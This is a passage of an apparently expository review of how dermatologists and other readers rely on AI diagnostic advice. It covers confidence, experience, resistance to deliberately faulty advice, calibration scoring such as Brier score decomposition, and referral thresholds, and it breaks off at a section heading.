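Much of the later work on confidence and experience builds on *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). Its 302 readers came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They viewed dermoscopic images in batches of 28, with four images for each of seven possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis for each image alone and then again with one of four kinds of support.

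| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, found by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

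The probability of malignancy was probably unhelpful because readers had to choose a specific diagnosis. A score of 84% malignant doesn't help a reader who already suspects cancer decide between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. It might have worked better for deciding whether to biopsy. The similar images required readers to work out the diagnosis themselves, and readers looked at fewer of them over time.

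Tschandl and colleagues used the first kind of support to study who changed their diagnosis. Readers with less than a year of dermoscopy experience changed theirs in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. Confidence made a larger difference, with readers of all levels changing 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of their unconfident ones. The most experienced readers gained 13.4 points in accuracy when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but had no statistically significant change (a loss of 0.7 points) when they were confident. Beginners tended to accept the AI's diagnosis over their own even when they were confident.

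The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that experts who are confident in a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it at all. Only 15 readers had more than ten years of experience, and the confidence interval for their confident answers runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. The researchers also did not ask readers how confident they were, but treated quick answers as confident ones. Experts probably answer quickly on easy lesions, which they get right anyway, so no advice could help them much there.

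Readers also switched more often when the AI gave its leading diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept a diagnosis that the AI had not ranked first, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. In a smaller test, 11 physicians reconsidered patients they had examined in person, without being told that the patients were their own. After seeing the AI's probabilities, they changed from excision to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions.

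Later experiments support the link between confidence and switching. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a non-medical reasoning task rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Relying on confidence this way makes sense only if confident answers are more often right.

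The evidence on experience is less consistent. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and describes several in which less experienced clinicians benefited most. In one, set in ordinary clinical care, physicians' accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.4% with AI, and the least experienced dermatologists improved most. The physicians also removed fewer harmless moles (84 of 190 instead of 104) without missing any melanomas.

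Küper and colleagues found that experienced dermatologists trusted and used the AI slightly less, but this made no clear difference to how much they benefited. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among those with more. In the CORA study, physicians at every level of experience improved. Experience may have mattered more in the 2020 study because its 302 readers ranged from near-beginners to leading specialists, whereas nearly all the participants in these two studies worked in dermatology.

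A reader's initial suspicion also matters, because missing a cancer is worse than removing a benign mole. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a benign-looking lesion if an AI called it malignant, while 73% said an AI's benign diagnosis would not make them less likely to biopsy a suspicious one. The survey measured stated intentions, but Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, observed a similar preference for false alarms over missed cancers in laypeople screening 15 skin images. A single RAIR can therefore combine a high score for advice that a lesion is malignant with a low score for advice that it is benign, so researchers studying skin cancer would do well to report the two separately.

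Cao and colleagues also varied how the AI expressed its uncertainty. Calibrating its probabilities did not significantly change how people relied on it. Presenting the calibrated probability as a frequency (so many out of a given number of similar cases) helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first answer.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

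After their main experiment, Tschandl and colleagues ran a second one with 155 readers to test the effect of faulty AI advice. They left the AI's probabilities unchanged for some images and rearranged them for others so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Readers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the faulty advice. Readers at every level of experience were vulnerable to the faulty advice, including those with more than ten years.

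These artificial errors differ from the mistakes a real model would make. A random diagnosis is often implausible, which should make the error easier to notice. But the false diagnosis could appear with the high probability originally assigned to the true one, whereas a well-calibrated model would usually assign lower probabilities to its wrong diagnoses. The experiment shows that faulty advice can mislead experts, but not how often a particular model would mislead them.

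General practitioners may be more vulnerable to wrong advice than dermatologists. In a pilot study, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 2021) showed 50 British GPs ten skin lesions, with patient details and the output of a fictitious AI. The AI was right about eight lesions, but it called one benign lesion malignant and one malignant lesion benign.

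With right advice, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on common, easily recognised lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on more ambiguous ones. On the two lesions with wrong advice, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, and correct management plans fell from 54% to 25%. The GPs did not become significantly less confident after taking the wrong advice.

According to the abstract, only 10% of the GPs could correctly disagree with the AI. This is the share of GPs (five out of 50) whom the researchers classed as "resilient" on an index that combines correct answers and false alarms. It doesn't mean that GPs accepted 90% of the wrong advice, since 22% of their final diagnoses for these lesions were right. The published percentages don't allow an exact RSR, but it was no higher than 48%, because GPs can have kept at most 22 of every 46 initially correct diagnoses.

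The resilient GPs were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly and were more confident in dermatology. That fits the idea that knowing the subject protects against bad advice, but a comparison involving five people can't establish it. The study included only two lesions with wrong advice, and the GPs knew it was a simulation. Three of the authors worked for Skin Analytics, a company that develops AI for skin cancer.

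Studies outside dermatology also suggest that experience partly protects readers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with supposed AI ratings. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong ratings cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8% and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

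In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced physicians most often followed the AI when it was wrong. They also most often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Telling them to trust the AI less would have made them follow fewer wrong suggestions but also reject more correct ones.

Comparing accuracy on right-advice and wrong-advice cases can exaggerate the harm of wrong advice. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists' final accuracy was 70.5% on lesions with right advice and 43.9% on lesions with wrong advice, a gap of nearly 27 points. But before seeing any advice, they had scored 67.3% and 51.0% on the same two sets. The researchers had chosen the five wrong-advice lesions at random, and these were evidently harder. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable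 AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data by comparing each final answer with the same person's first answer to the same lesion. On this measure, wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7.1 points.

### Spotting an error or sticking to an answer

A reader who never changes an answer will have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, even if they noticed none of the AI's errors. One who always copies the AI will have the opposite scores, and one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will get about 50% on both. In all three cases the two scores add up to about 100%, so a rough test of whether readers can tell right advice from wrong is whether their scores add up to more than that.

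*Beyond AI advice* makes a broad comparison by pooling ten datasets on tasks that range from detecting skin cancer to spotting fake videos. Liu also calculated both scores for 244 people who judged the period of 24 paintings and received wrong advice on five of them.

| Study | Readers | RAIR | RSR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 46 physicians | 64% | 65% | 129% |
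| *Beyond AI advice* | 1,229 people, including dermatologists | 34% | 80% | 114% |
| Liu, paintings | 244 people, mostly non-experts | 31% | 67% | 97% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 10% | 86% | 96% |

The dermatologists in the last row had the highest RSR, but judging by their scores, they gave in to wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than they accepted right advice (10%). The scoring probably explains part of this. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 on the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who correctly rated a mole at 35 and moved to 45 after wrong advice was therefore scored as switching to a wrong answer, while one who rated a melanoma at 25 and moved to 55 after right advice was still scored as wrong. The weight of advice does not depend on these cut-offs, and it shows that the dermatologists moved slightly more towards right advice than towards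 wrong advice.

Among the people judging paintings, those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. This trade-off was weaker among the dermatologists. Liu concludes that researchers should always report results for right and wrong advice together, because otherwise a warning or training course could look successful when it had only discouraged people from using the AI.

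*Beyond AI advice* provides a comparison for the RSR of 80%. When a person and the AI disagreed, the researchers checked what a second person had answered without seeing any advice. If the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time. If the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, whereas people who had already committed to another answer switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. Much of the apparent resistance to bad advice therefore seems to come from people's attachment to their first answer, which also leads them to reject good advice. The researchers found no systematic difference in this respect between people who were good at the task and those who were bad at it.

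## What do confidence and referral ratings measure?

Readers tend to keep the answers they feel sure of and change the ones they doubt, so how they use advice depends partly on how well they judge their own answers. Researchers usually measure this with confidence ratings, and some also ask whether the reader would monitor the lesion, take a biopsy or refer the patient.

### Which confidence scales can show calibration?

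Researchers can measure calibration only when each point on the confidence scale stands for a definite chance of being right. For example, participants in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) chose one of three diagnoses for each image, then rated their confidence from 33%, the chance of guessing correctly, to 100%. Most studies of dermatologists using AI have used looser scales. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number meant more confidence but didn't correspond to a particular percentage.

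| Study | Confidence scale | Can it show calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Helm and colleagues | 33% to 100% | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 0 to 100% | Yes |
| Maron and colleagues | 0 to 10 | Only by assuming what each point means |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 1 to 10 | Only by assuming what each point means |
| Gassner and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Only by assuming what each point means |
| Yan and colleagues, 128 conditions | 1 (not at all confident) to 4 (highly confident) | No |
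| Witkowski and colleagues | 0 (no confidence) to 3 (high confidence) | No |

Researchers can convert a looser scale into percentages, but how overconfident clinicians appear depends on the conversion. In the second phase of the 2024 explanation study, clinicians saw an AI diagnosis of melanoma or naevus for each lesion. Their average confidence was about 7.5 out of 10 and their balanced accuracy was 72.3%. If 7.5 means 75%, they were overconfident by about 3 percentage points. But nobody choosing between two diagnoses should be less than 50% sure of the one they picked, so 1 could equally mean 50% and 10 mean 100%. A rating of 7.5 would then mean 86%, and they would be overconfident by about 14 points.

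Looser scales can still show whether readers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because this requires only that higher ratings mean more confidence.

A slider with 100 positions solves the problem only if readers know what the positions mean. Küper and colleagues' slider ran from benign to malignant, so a setting of 70 could mean a 70% chance of cancer or just a fairly worrying lesion. Readers may also leave the slider at its default, as most did in an experiment by Groh and colleagues.

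Confidence in a diagnosis also differs from the probability of cancer. If melanoma and naevus are the only options, a dermatologist who is 70% sure of a naevus must put the chance of melanoma at 30%. With seven options, the other 30% covers six diagnoses, so the dermatologist's estimate for melanoma could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

### How do researchers score confidence?

The Brier score measures how far each confidence rating was from the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and confidence is a number between 0 and 1.

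Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A reader who is always certain and always right scores 0. One who says 50% every time scores 0.25, however many answers are right.

A poor Brier score can have several causes. To separate them, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = average of (confidence − accuracy at that confidence)²
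- resolution = average of (accuracy at that confidence − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Each group is weighted by its number of answers. Resolution is high when a reader's confident answers are right much more often than their doubtful ones. It is subtracted from the total because a lower Brier score is better. The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. With a slider, researchers have to group nearby ratings, so the split is approximate.

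A simpler measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps without squaring them:

expected calibration error = average of |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|

Suppose a reader diagnoses 40 lesions, with 90% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap from confidence | Gap from overall accuracy of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
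| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 5 points |

The two groups are the same size, so each has a weight of one half:

- calibration error = ½ × 0.20² + ½ × 0² = 0.02
- resolution = ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.05² = 0.0025
- uncertainty = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275
- Brier score = 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245
- expected calibration error = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10

This reader would have scored better by saying 65% every time, which would have given a Brier score of 0.2275. The confident answers were right only slightly more often than the doubtful ones, and the reader greatly exaggerated the difference. Saying 70% instead of 90% would still have separated the two groups of answers and would have lowered the score to 0.225.

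Many studies report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, because neither calibration error nor expected calibration error shows whether a reader was too sure or not sure enough. In the example, overconfidence is 75% − 65%, or 10 points. Opposite mistakes cancel out, so a reader who is 20 points too sure on half the lesions and 20 points too unsure on the other half has an overconfidence of zero but an expected calibration error of 0.20.

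In a study of AI advice, the Brier score can improve just because readers get more answers right. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, the uncertainty term falls from 0.2275 to 0.16, and the Brier score falls by the same amount if calibration error and resolution don't change. Researchers need to report the three terms separately to show whether readers have become better at judging their own answers.

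They also need a lot of answers. Each clinician in the 2024 explanation study rated only 15 images. A clinician who reports 70% confidence on all 15, and has a 70% chance of being right on each, will still miss perfect calibration by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. Pooling everyone's answers gives a more stable result, but it describes the group, in which overconfident and underconfident clinicians may balance out.

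### How well calibrated are readers without AI?

Helm and colleagues provide some of the few dermatology figures on a true percentage scale. The number of participants is 68 in the abstract and 67 in the methods section, but the three groups add up to 69: 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 board-certified dermatologists. Participants diagnosed 50 clinical photographs of biopsy-confirmed conditions. About 70% showed growths or other lesions, and the rest showed inflammatory or pigment conditions. Each photograph came with the correct diagnosis and two plausible wrong ones added by a dermatologist, but no patient history or dermoscopic images.

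| Measure | Dermatologists | Residents | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 6.3 points | 5.5 points | 14.8 points |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Correlation between confidence and choice of next step | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

All three groups were overconfident, the students most of all. They were less accurate than the residents but not significantly less confident, so they seem to have been largely unaware of how much they didn't know.

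The correlations are gamma coefficients, which compare pairs of answers by the same person. A gamma of 0.35 means that when a dermatologist gave different confidence ratings to a right and a wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating about 68% of the time. For students the figure was about 54%, barely above the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Helm and colleagues also call this measure resolution, but its formula differs from the one for resolution in the Brier score, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

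Residents' overconfidence varied widely, with an average of 5.5 points and a standard deviation of 10.2, so some of them must have been underconfident. A tutorial that warned every resident against overconfidence could make calibration worse among those who were underconfident. Helm and colleagues did not test any training, so their study does not show whether practice can correct these individual errors.

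Slower answers tended to be less confident and less accurate. Dermatologists were right on 80% of their quickest answers and 50% of their slowest, while residents got 57% of their slowest answers right. This gives some support to Tschandl and colleagues' decision to treat quick answers as confident ones.

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. Excluding four easy images used to catch inattentive participants, the share of people who got an image right ranged from 7% to 88%. Even the lowest permitted rating, 33%, is far too high for an image that only 7% get right. Clinicians who are 6 points overconfident on a set with images like these might be well calibrated, or even underconfident, on the easier cases that most clinics mainly see. The participants were also volunteers from academic centres. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the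 exact figures because everyone saw the same images.

### Does AI raise confidence more than accuracy?

The three phases of Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study used the same images and were at least two weeks apart. From the second phase on, participants knew the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and before the third they could watch a video on interpreting its explanations. The article describes this preparation, but its *Reporting summary* does not.

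Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with an AI diagnosis. Adding an explanation raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose with the AI diagnosis and again, by a statistically significant amount, with the explanation. Explanations therefore made clinicians more confident without detectably improving their accuracy.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25%, but the average ratings in the article imply a rise from about 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, or about 3.5%. The larger figure probably comes from averaging the percentage change on each image. That method gives increases more weight than decreases, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a change from 4 to 2 counts as −50%.

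Greater confidence can make calibration better or worse. For example, a dermatologist might be right 70% of the time and 76% confident on average, which is about the overconfidence that Helm and colleagues found. If an AI diagnosis raises her accuracy to 80% and her confidence to 82%, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2. If an explanation then raises her confidence to 90% but leaves her accuracy at 80%, the gap grows to 10 points, larger than it was without AI. If she had started out underconfident, the same rise in confidence could have improved her calibration. The 2024 study can't show whether calibration improved or worsened, because a rating of 7.8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning.

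Some signs suggest that the added confidence was not very selective. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, though this increase could be due to chance. In the third phase, clinicians learned whether the AI had found strong or weak evidence for its diagnosis, but they were almost as confident when the evidence was weak (7.69) as when it was strong (7.82), and they trusted the AI equally in both cases.

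Chanda and colleagues note that dermatologists' confidence had not risen with AI in Maron and colleagues' earlier study. They suggest this may be because that study's AI gave uncalibrated confidence scores, whereas their own AI's scores were calibrated. Calibration can't explain the first rise in confidence in their own study, though, because that rise came in the second phase, when the AI showed its diagnosis without any indication of certainty.

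In their eye-tracking follow-up, Chanda and colleagues counted fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot, instead of asking for confidence ratings. They wanted a more objective measure than self-reports, which can reflect what participants think the researchers expect. Dermatologists made an average of 19.6 fixations per image when they disagreed with the AI's diagnosis and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations on the screen, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7.

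Fixations are a poor substitute for a confidence rating, although disagreement evidently made dermatologists look longer. Dermatologists may pause because the lesion is puzzling or because there is an explanation to read. The number of fixations correlated only weakly with image difficulty when the AI gave a diagnosis alone (0.14), and practically not at all when it added an explanation (0.01).

Accuracy improved by 2.8 points with explanations in this study. Chanda and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the result differed from 2024, including a more accurate AI and simpler explanations. They also note that the earlier participants had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, while the later ones only had to make a diagnosis. If those ratings took attention away from the lesion, they may have slightly reduced the benefit of the explanations. Nobody has tested this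 by randomly assigning dermatologists to give ratings or not.

Yan and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy both rose when clinicians used PanDerm to help diagnose a wide range of skin diseases. This experiment was separate from the skin cancer study on DermaChallenge. In it, 37 clinicians diagnosed photographs covering 128 conditions. Twenty worked in dermatology, and the others were mostly general practitioners and junior doctors. Each clinician saw up to 50 cases. For each case, they typed in a diagnosis and up to two alternatives, which they could revise after seeing PanDerm's top three suggestions.

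Average confidence rose from 2.17 to 2.42 on the four-point scale. Clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 63.4% of cases, up from 54.0%. Assessors also graded each leading diagnosis from 1 (a potentially dangerous mistake) to 4 (an exact match), and the average grade rose from 2.83 to 3.08.

Confidence and diagnostic grade both rose by 0.25 on a four-point scale, but the match is a coincidence, because the step from "somewhat confident" to "confident" has no natural equivalent among the grades of error. Clinicians became more confident and more accurate, but these results can't establish whether one increased more than the other. Judging that would require at least separate confidence ratings for right and wrong diagnoses.

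Gassner and colleagues do report them separately. They asked one experienced dermatologist and eight residents in Zurich to diagnose 100 dermoscopic images each. After a day's break, the participants saw the same images again, turned upside down, next to six similar images with known diagnoses.

| | Without similar images | With similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| Confidence when right (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 4.03 |
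| Confidence when wrong (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.90 |

Confidence rose mostly on correct answers, so the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened from 0.63 to 1.13 points. This is a much better sign than a rise in average confidence. One resident was at first about equally confident whether right or wrong (3.03 and 3.05), but with the similar images averaged 3.56 on right answers and 2.71 on wrong ones. Another's confidence in wrong answers rose from 2.26 to 3.33.

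The similar images had a much larger effect here than in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, where they did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that choosing the most common diagnosis among the six images would have been right 89% of the time. Participants also had an obvious reason to feel confident when all six images had the same diagnosis. The study had nine participants and only a day between the two rounds, so it can't show how far the pattern would hold elsewhere.

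### When is a lesion worth referring?

Whether to refer a patient depends on how likely cancer is and on how bad it would be to refer needlessly or to miss a cancer.

Let p be the chance of cancer. Not referring has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Referring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a needless referral. Referral is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless referral

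Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. The threshold would be higher for a less dangerous disease or a more burdensome procedure. The formula assumes that the specialist will recognise any cancer referred to them. If they might miss it too, referral does less good and the threshold rises.

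Suppose a reader sees 1,000 lesions that each have an 8% chance of being cancer, but estimates the chance at 2%. Because 2% is below the 5% threshold for referral, the reader refers none of them and misses about 80 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless referrals, this is as bad as 1,520 needless referrals, whereas referring every lesion would have caused only about 920. The reader applies the right threshold consistently, but makes the wrong decision every time because the estimates are poorly calibrated.

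Another reader, who puts the chance at 20%, is further from the truth but correctly refers all 1,000 patients. The usual scores rate this reader, who misses no cancers, as worse than the one who misses 80. Their calibration errors are 0.0144 and 0.0036, respectively. For referral decisions, small errors near the threshold matter more than large errors elsewhere, and a single calibration score for the whole scale can hide them.

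Few clinicians could say how much worse they consider missing a melanoma than removing a benign lesion, and we can infer this only roughly from their decisions. Gassner and colleagues cite a study in which even experts removed five benign lesions for every melanoma, so about 17% of the lesions they removed were melanomas. The experts must have been willing to remove lesions with a lower probability of melanoma than 17%, because that average includes lesions that were obviously melanoma.

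Confidence in the diagnosis can't replace the probability of cancer when deciding whether to biopsy. A dermatologist who is 90% sure that a lesion is a melanoma should arrange a biopsy, while one who is 99% sure that it is a mole should usually leave it alone. If the dermatologist is only 90% sure that it is a mole, the right choice depends on whether the remaining 10% is mostly melanoma or mostly other harmless growths.

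Helm and colleagues report that dermatologists' confidence was much more closely correlated with their next step than students' confidence was, and treat this as a sign of better decision-making. It may be, but the measure compares "do nothing" with every other choice, whatever the diagnosis. A reader who confidently biopsies melanomas and confidently ignores moles could make excellent decisions and still have a correlation near zero.

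The ten melanomas in the same study show why it is still worth asking participants what they would do next. Participants diagnosed them correctly 62.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.2%, and only four people recognised all ten. In 12.1% of the assessments, they chose another diagnosis and recommended doing nothing. So in about two-thirds of the misdiagnoses, they still recommended a test, a second opinion or some treatment. Some of those patients would have been treated for the wrong disease, but many would have had another chance of a correct diagnosis.

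Scoring only the diagnosis can hide such decisions. In the 2024 explanation study, Chanda and colleagues let clinicians choose between "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" and "melanoma", but counted the first two as the same diagnosis. A clinician who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma got no credit, although the patient would have had the cancer removed. If AI advice moved that clinician from "leave in" to "excise", the improvement would not appear in the accuracy figures.

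### Does AI improve referral and biopsy decisions?

Witkowski and colleagues asked the 36 dermatologists to diagnose each of the 50 lesions and decide how to manage it. The table shows how often they called a lesion malignant and how often they would have taken a biopsy or referred the patient instead of monitoring the lesion.

| Information available | Malignant lesions: called malignant | Malignant lesions: biopsy or referral | Benign lesions: called malignant | Benign lesions: biopsy or referral |
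|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical photograph | 63.4% | 70.0% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Dermoscopic image added | 78.8% | 84.3% | 24.1% | 31.6% |
| AI result added | 86.1% | 91.1% | 19.3% | 29.0% |

In every round, dermatologists biopsied or referred more lesions than they called malignant, as they should if their threshold for action is a probability of malignancy well below 50%. With the AI result, they acted on more of the malignant lesions and fewer of the benign ones, which is an improvement however one weighs missed malignancies against unnecessary biopsies and referrals.

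The size of the improvement does depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the mix of patients. Suppose that one lesion in 20 is malignant and that a miss is 19 times as harmful as a needless referral. If the study's rates held, the mistakes on 1,000 lesions would do as much harm as about 449 needless referrals without the AI and 360 with it. Most of the harm that remained with the AI would come from mistakes on benign lesions, which were half of the lesions in the study but would be 95% here.

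Dermatologists chose biopsy in 97 of 144 melanoma assessments from clinical photographs, in 125 after they also saw the dermoscopic image, and in 133 after they also saw the AI result. The dermoscopic image increased biopsy choices more than the AI result did, though repeat viewing may account for some of each increase.

Better diagnosis doesn't always change decisions much. In Jain and colleagues' 2021 primary care study of many skin conditions, AI raised physicians' agreement with the dermatologists' diagnosis from 48% to 58% and nurse practitioners' from 46% to 58%. The share of cases they wanted to refer fell by only about 3 percentage points, and the share they wanted to biopsy fell by 1 point among physicians and 2 among nurse practitioners. Fewer referrals are good only if the patients no longer referred didn't need a specialist, so the totals don't show whether these decisions improved.

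For members of the public, AI seems to help more with naming a skin condition than with deciding what to do about it. Sayres and colleagues randomly assigned 2,345 US adults who had recently looked up a skin concern to use either an AI application or an ordinary web search. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that 62.3% of the AI group felt confident they had identified the condition, compared with 41.2% of the search group. It also reports that the AI group was more accurate but did not better understand what to do next. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) instead describes modest gains in next-step decisions. In both accounts, confidence in identifying the condition improved more than knowledge of whether to see a doctor.

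A clinic might refer patients whenever the AI reports low confidence, so that it doesn't have to rely on the reader's judgement. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* suggests this would work badly with the models it tested: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each confidence level from 1 to 5, the study measured how often at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis as the model. At level 5, the highest, at least one dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis in 67% of cases for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

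These models' confidence in their leading diagnosis is nearly the same for every patient, so it can't be used to choose whom to refer. Diagnoses with higher confidence did match the dermatologists' more often, but this comparison included each model's second and third suggestions, which tend to have lower confidence than the first and are less likely to be right.

These were cheaper models, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems of late 2026. The study also measured agreement with dermatologists rather than with biopsy results, and the dermatologists often disagreed with one another. Still, a clinic would need evidence that a newer model's confidence ratings vary with the difficulty of the case before using them to decide on referrals. The ratings in this study mostly stayed close to 4, so referring every case rated below 4 would send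 very few patients to a specialist, while referring every case rated below 5 would send most of them.

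## What does feedback after every case teach a reader?

Most of the papers described so far do not mention telling readers which of their answers were right. Such feedback gives readers a chance to correct a mistaken view of their own skill or the model's. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave it to more than 1,100 physicians in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Their experiment provides one of the few signs that clinicians adjust to a model's accuracy as they go along.

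### Ten images, with the answer after each

The readers came from 39 countries and included 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. They used a website with 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly rashes rather than the moles and tumours shown in other reader studies. Eight of the diseases made up 78% of the images. These included eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a harmless rash.

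Everyone first saw the same image, a woman with acne, as an attention check. For each image, readers typed up to three diagnoses, could set a confidence slider, and ticked a box if they would order a biopsy. Physicians who were not dermatologists could also ask for a dermatologist's opinion. If the reader's list did not already contain the model's suggestion, the next page showed it, and the reader could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. The site then showed the correct diagnosis and the most common wrong one, and readers who had listed the right disease also saw digital fireworks. After ten images, readers saw a bar chart comparing the accuracy of the model, the specialists and the generalists.

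In the instructions, Groh and colleagues warned that the model "is not perfectly accurate" but didn't say how accurate it was. They wanted to see how readily physicians would accept suggestions from models of different accuracy without a stated figure influencing them. They also note that physicians in practice may know a tool is approved but not how well it works on their own patients. Until the bar chart appeared, readers could judge the model only from its suggestions and the answers that followed.

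### How accurate were the readers?

The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who recognised the acne and completed at least ten images. The table shows how accurately they diagnosed the eight main diseases, both alone and with the weaker of the experiment's two models.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, alone | 27% | 13% |
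| Leading diagnosis right, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis on the list, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because readers had a single photograph, no patient history and no set of options to choose from. The AI's suggestion could lengthen a reader's list from three diagnoses to four, but this hardly inflated the last row. The figures were almost the same (59% and 46%) when Groh and colleagues let an accepted suggestion replace the third diagnosis instead.

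Wrong suggestions seem to have done little damage. When the model was wrong, readers replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The RSR is probably below 98%, because the 2% appears to be a share of all cases where the model was wrong, including the many in which the reader's leading diagnosis was already wrong. If dermatologists were right on 27% of these cases and primary care physicians on 13%, then 2% of the cases would be about 7% of the dermatologists' correct diagnoses and 15% of the primary care physicians'. When the model and all three of the reader's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%.

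Readers were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The weaker model widened this gap by 5 points among primary care physicians, even though the model was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the eight main diseases. Groh and colleagues found no clear widening among dermatologists. They suggest that the model prompted primary care physicians to consider diseases they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. Feedback didn't prevent the gap from widening, and a reader could hardly have noticed the problem from ten images, only about three of which would show dark skin.

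Among the minority who moved the confidence slider from its default of 50%, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.14 to 0.17. Dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy in 28% of cases, and primary care physicians in 7%. Primary care physicians would have asked for a dermatologist's opinion in 28% of cases. Both groups were less likely to biopsy cutaneous T-cell lymphoma on dark skin than on light skin. Readers chose these options before seeing the model's suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suggestion changed their decisions.

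### Did readers notice how good their model was?

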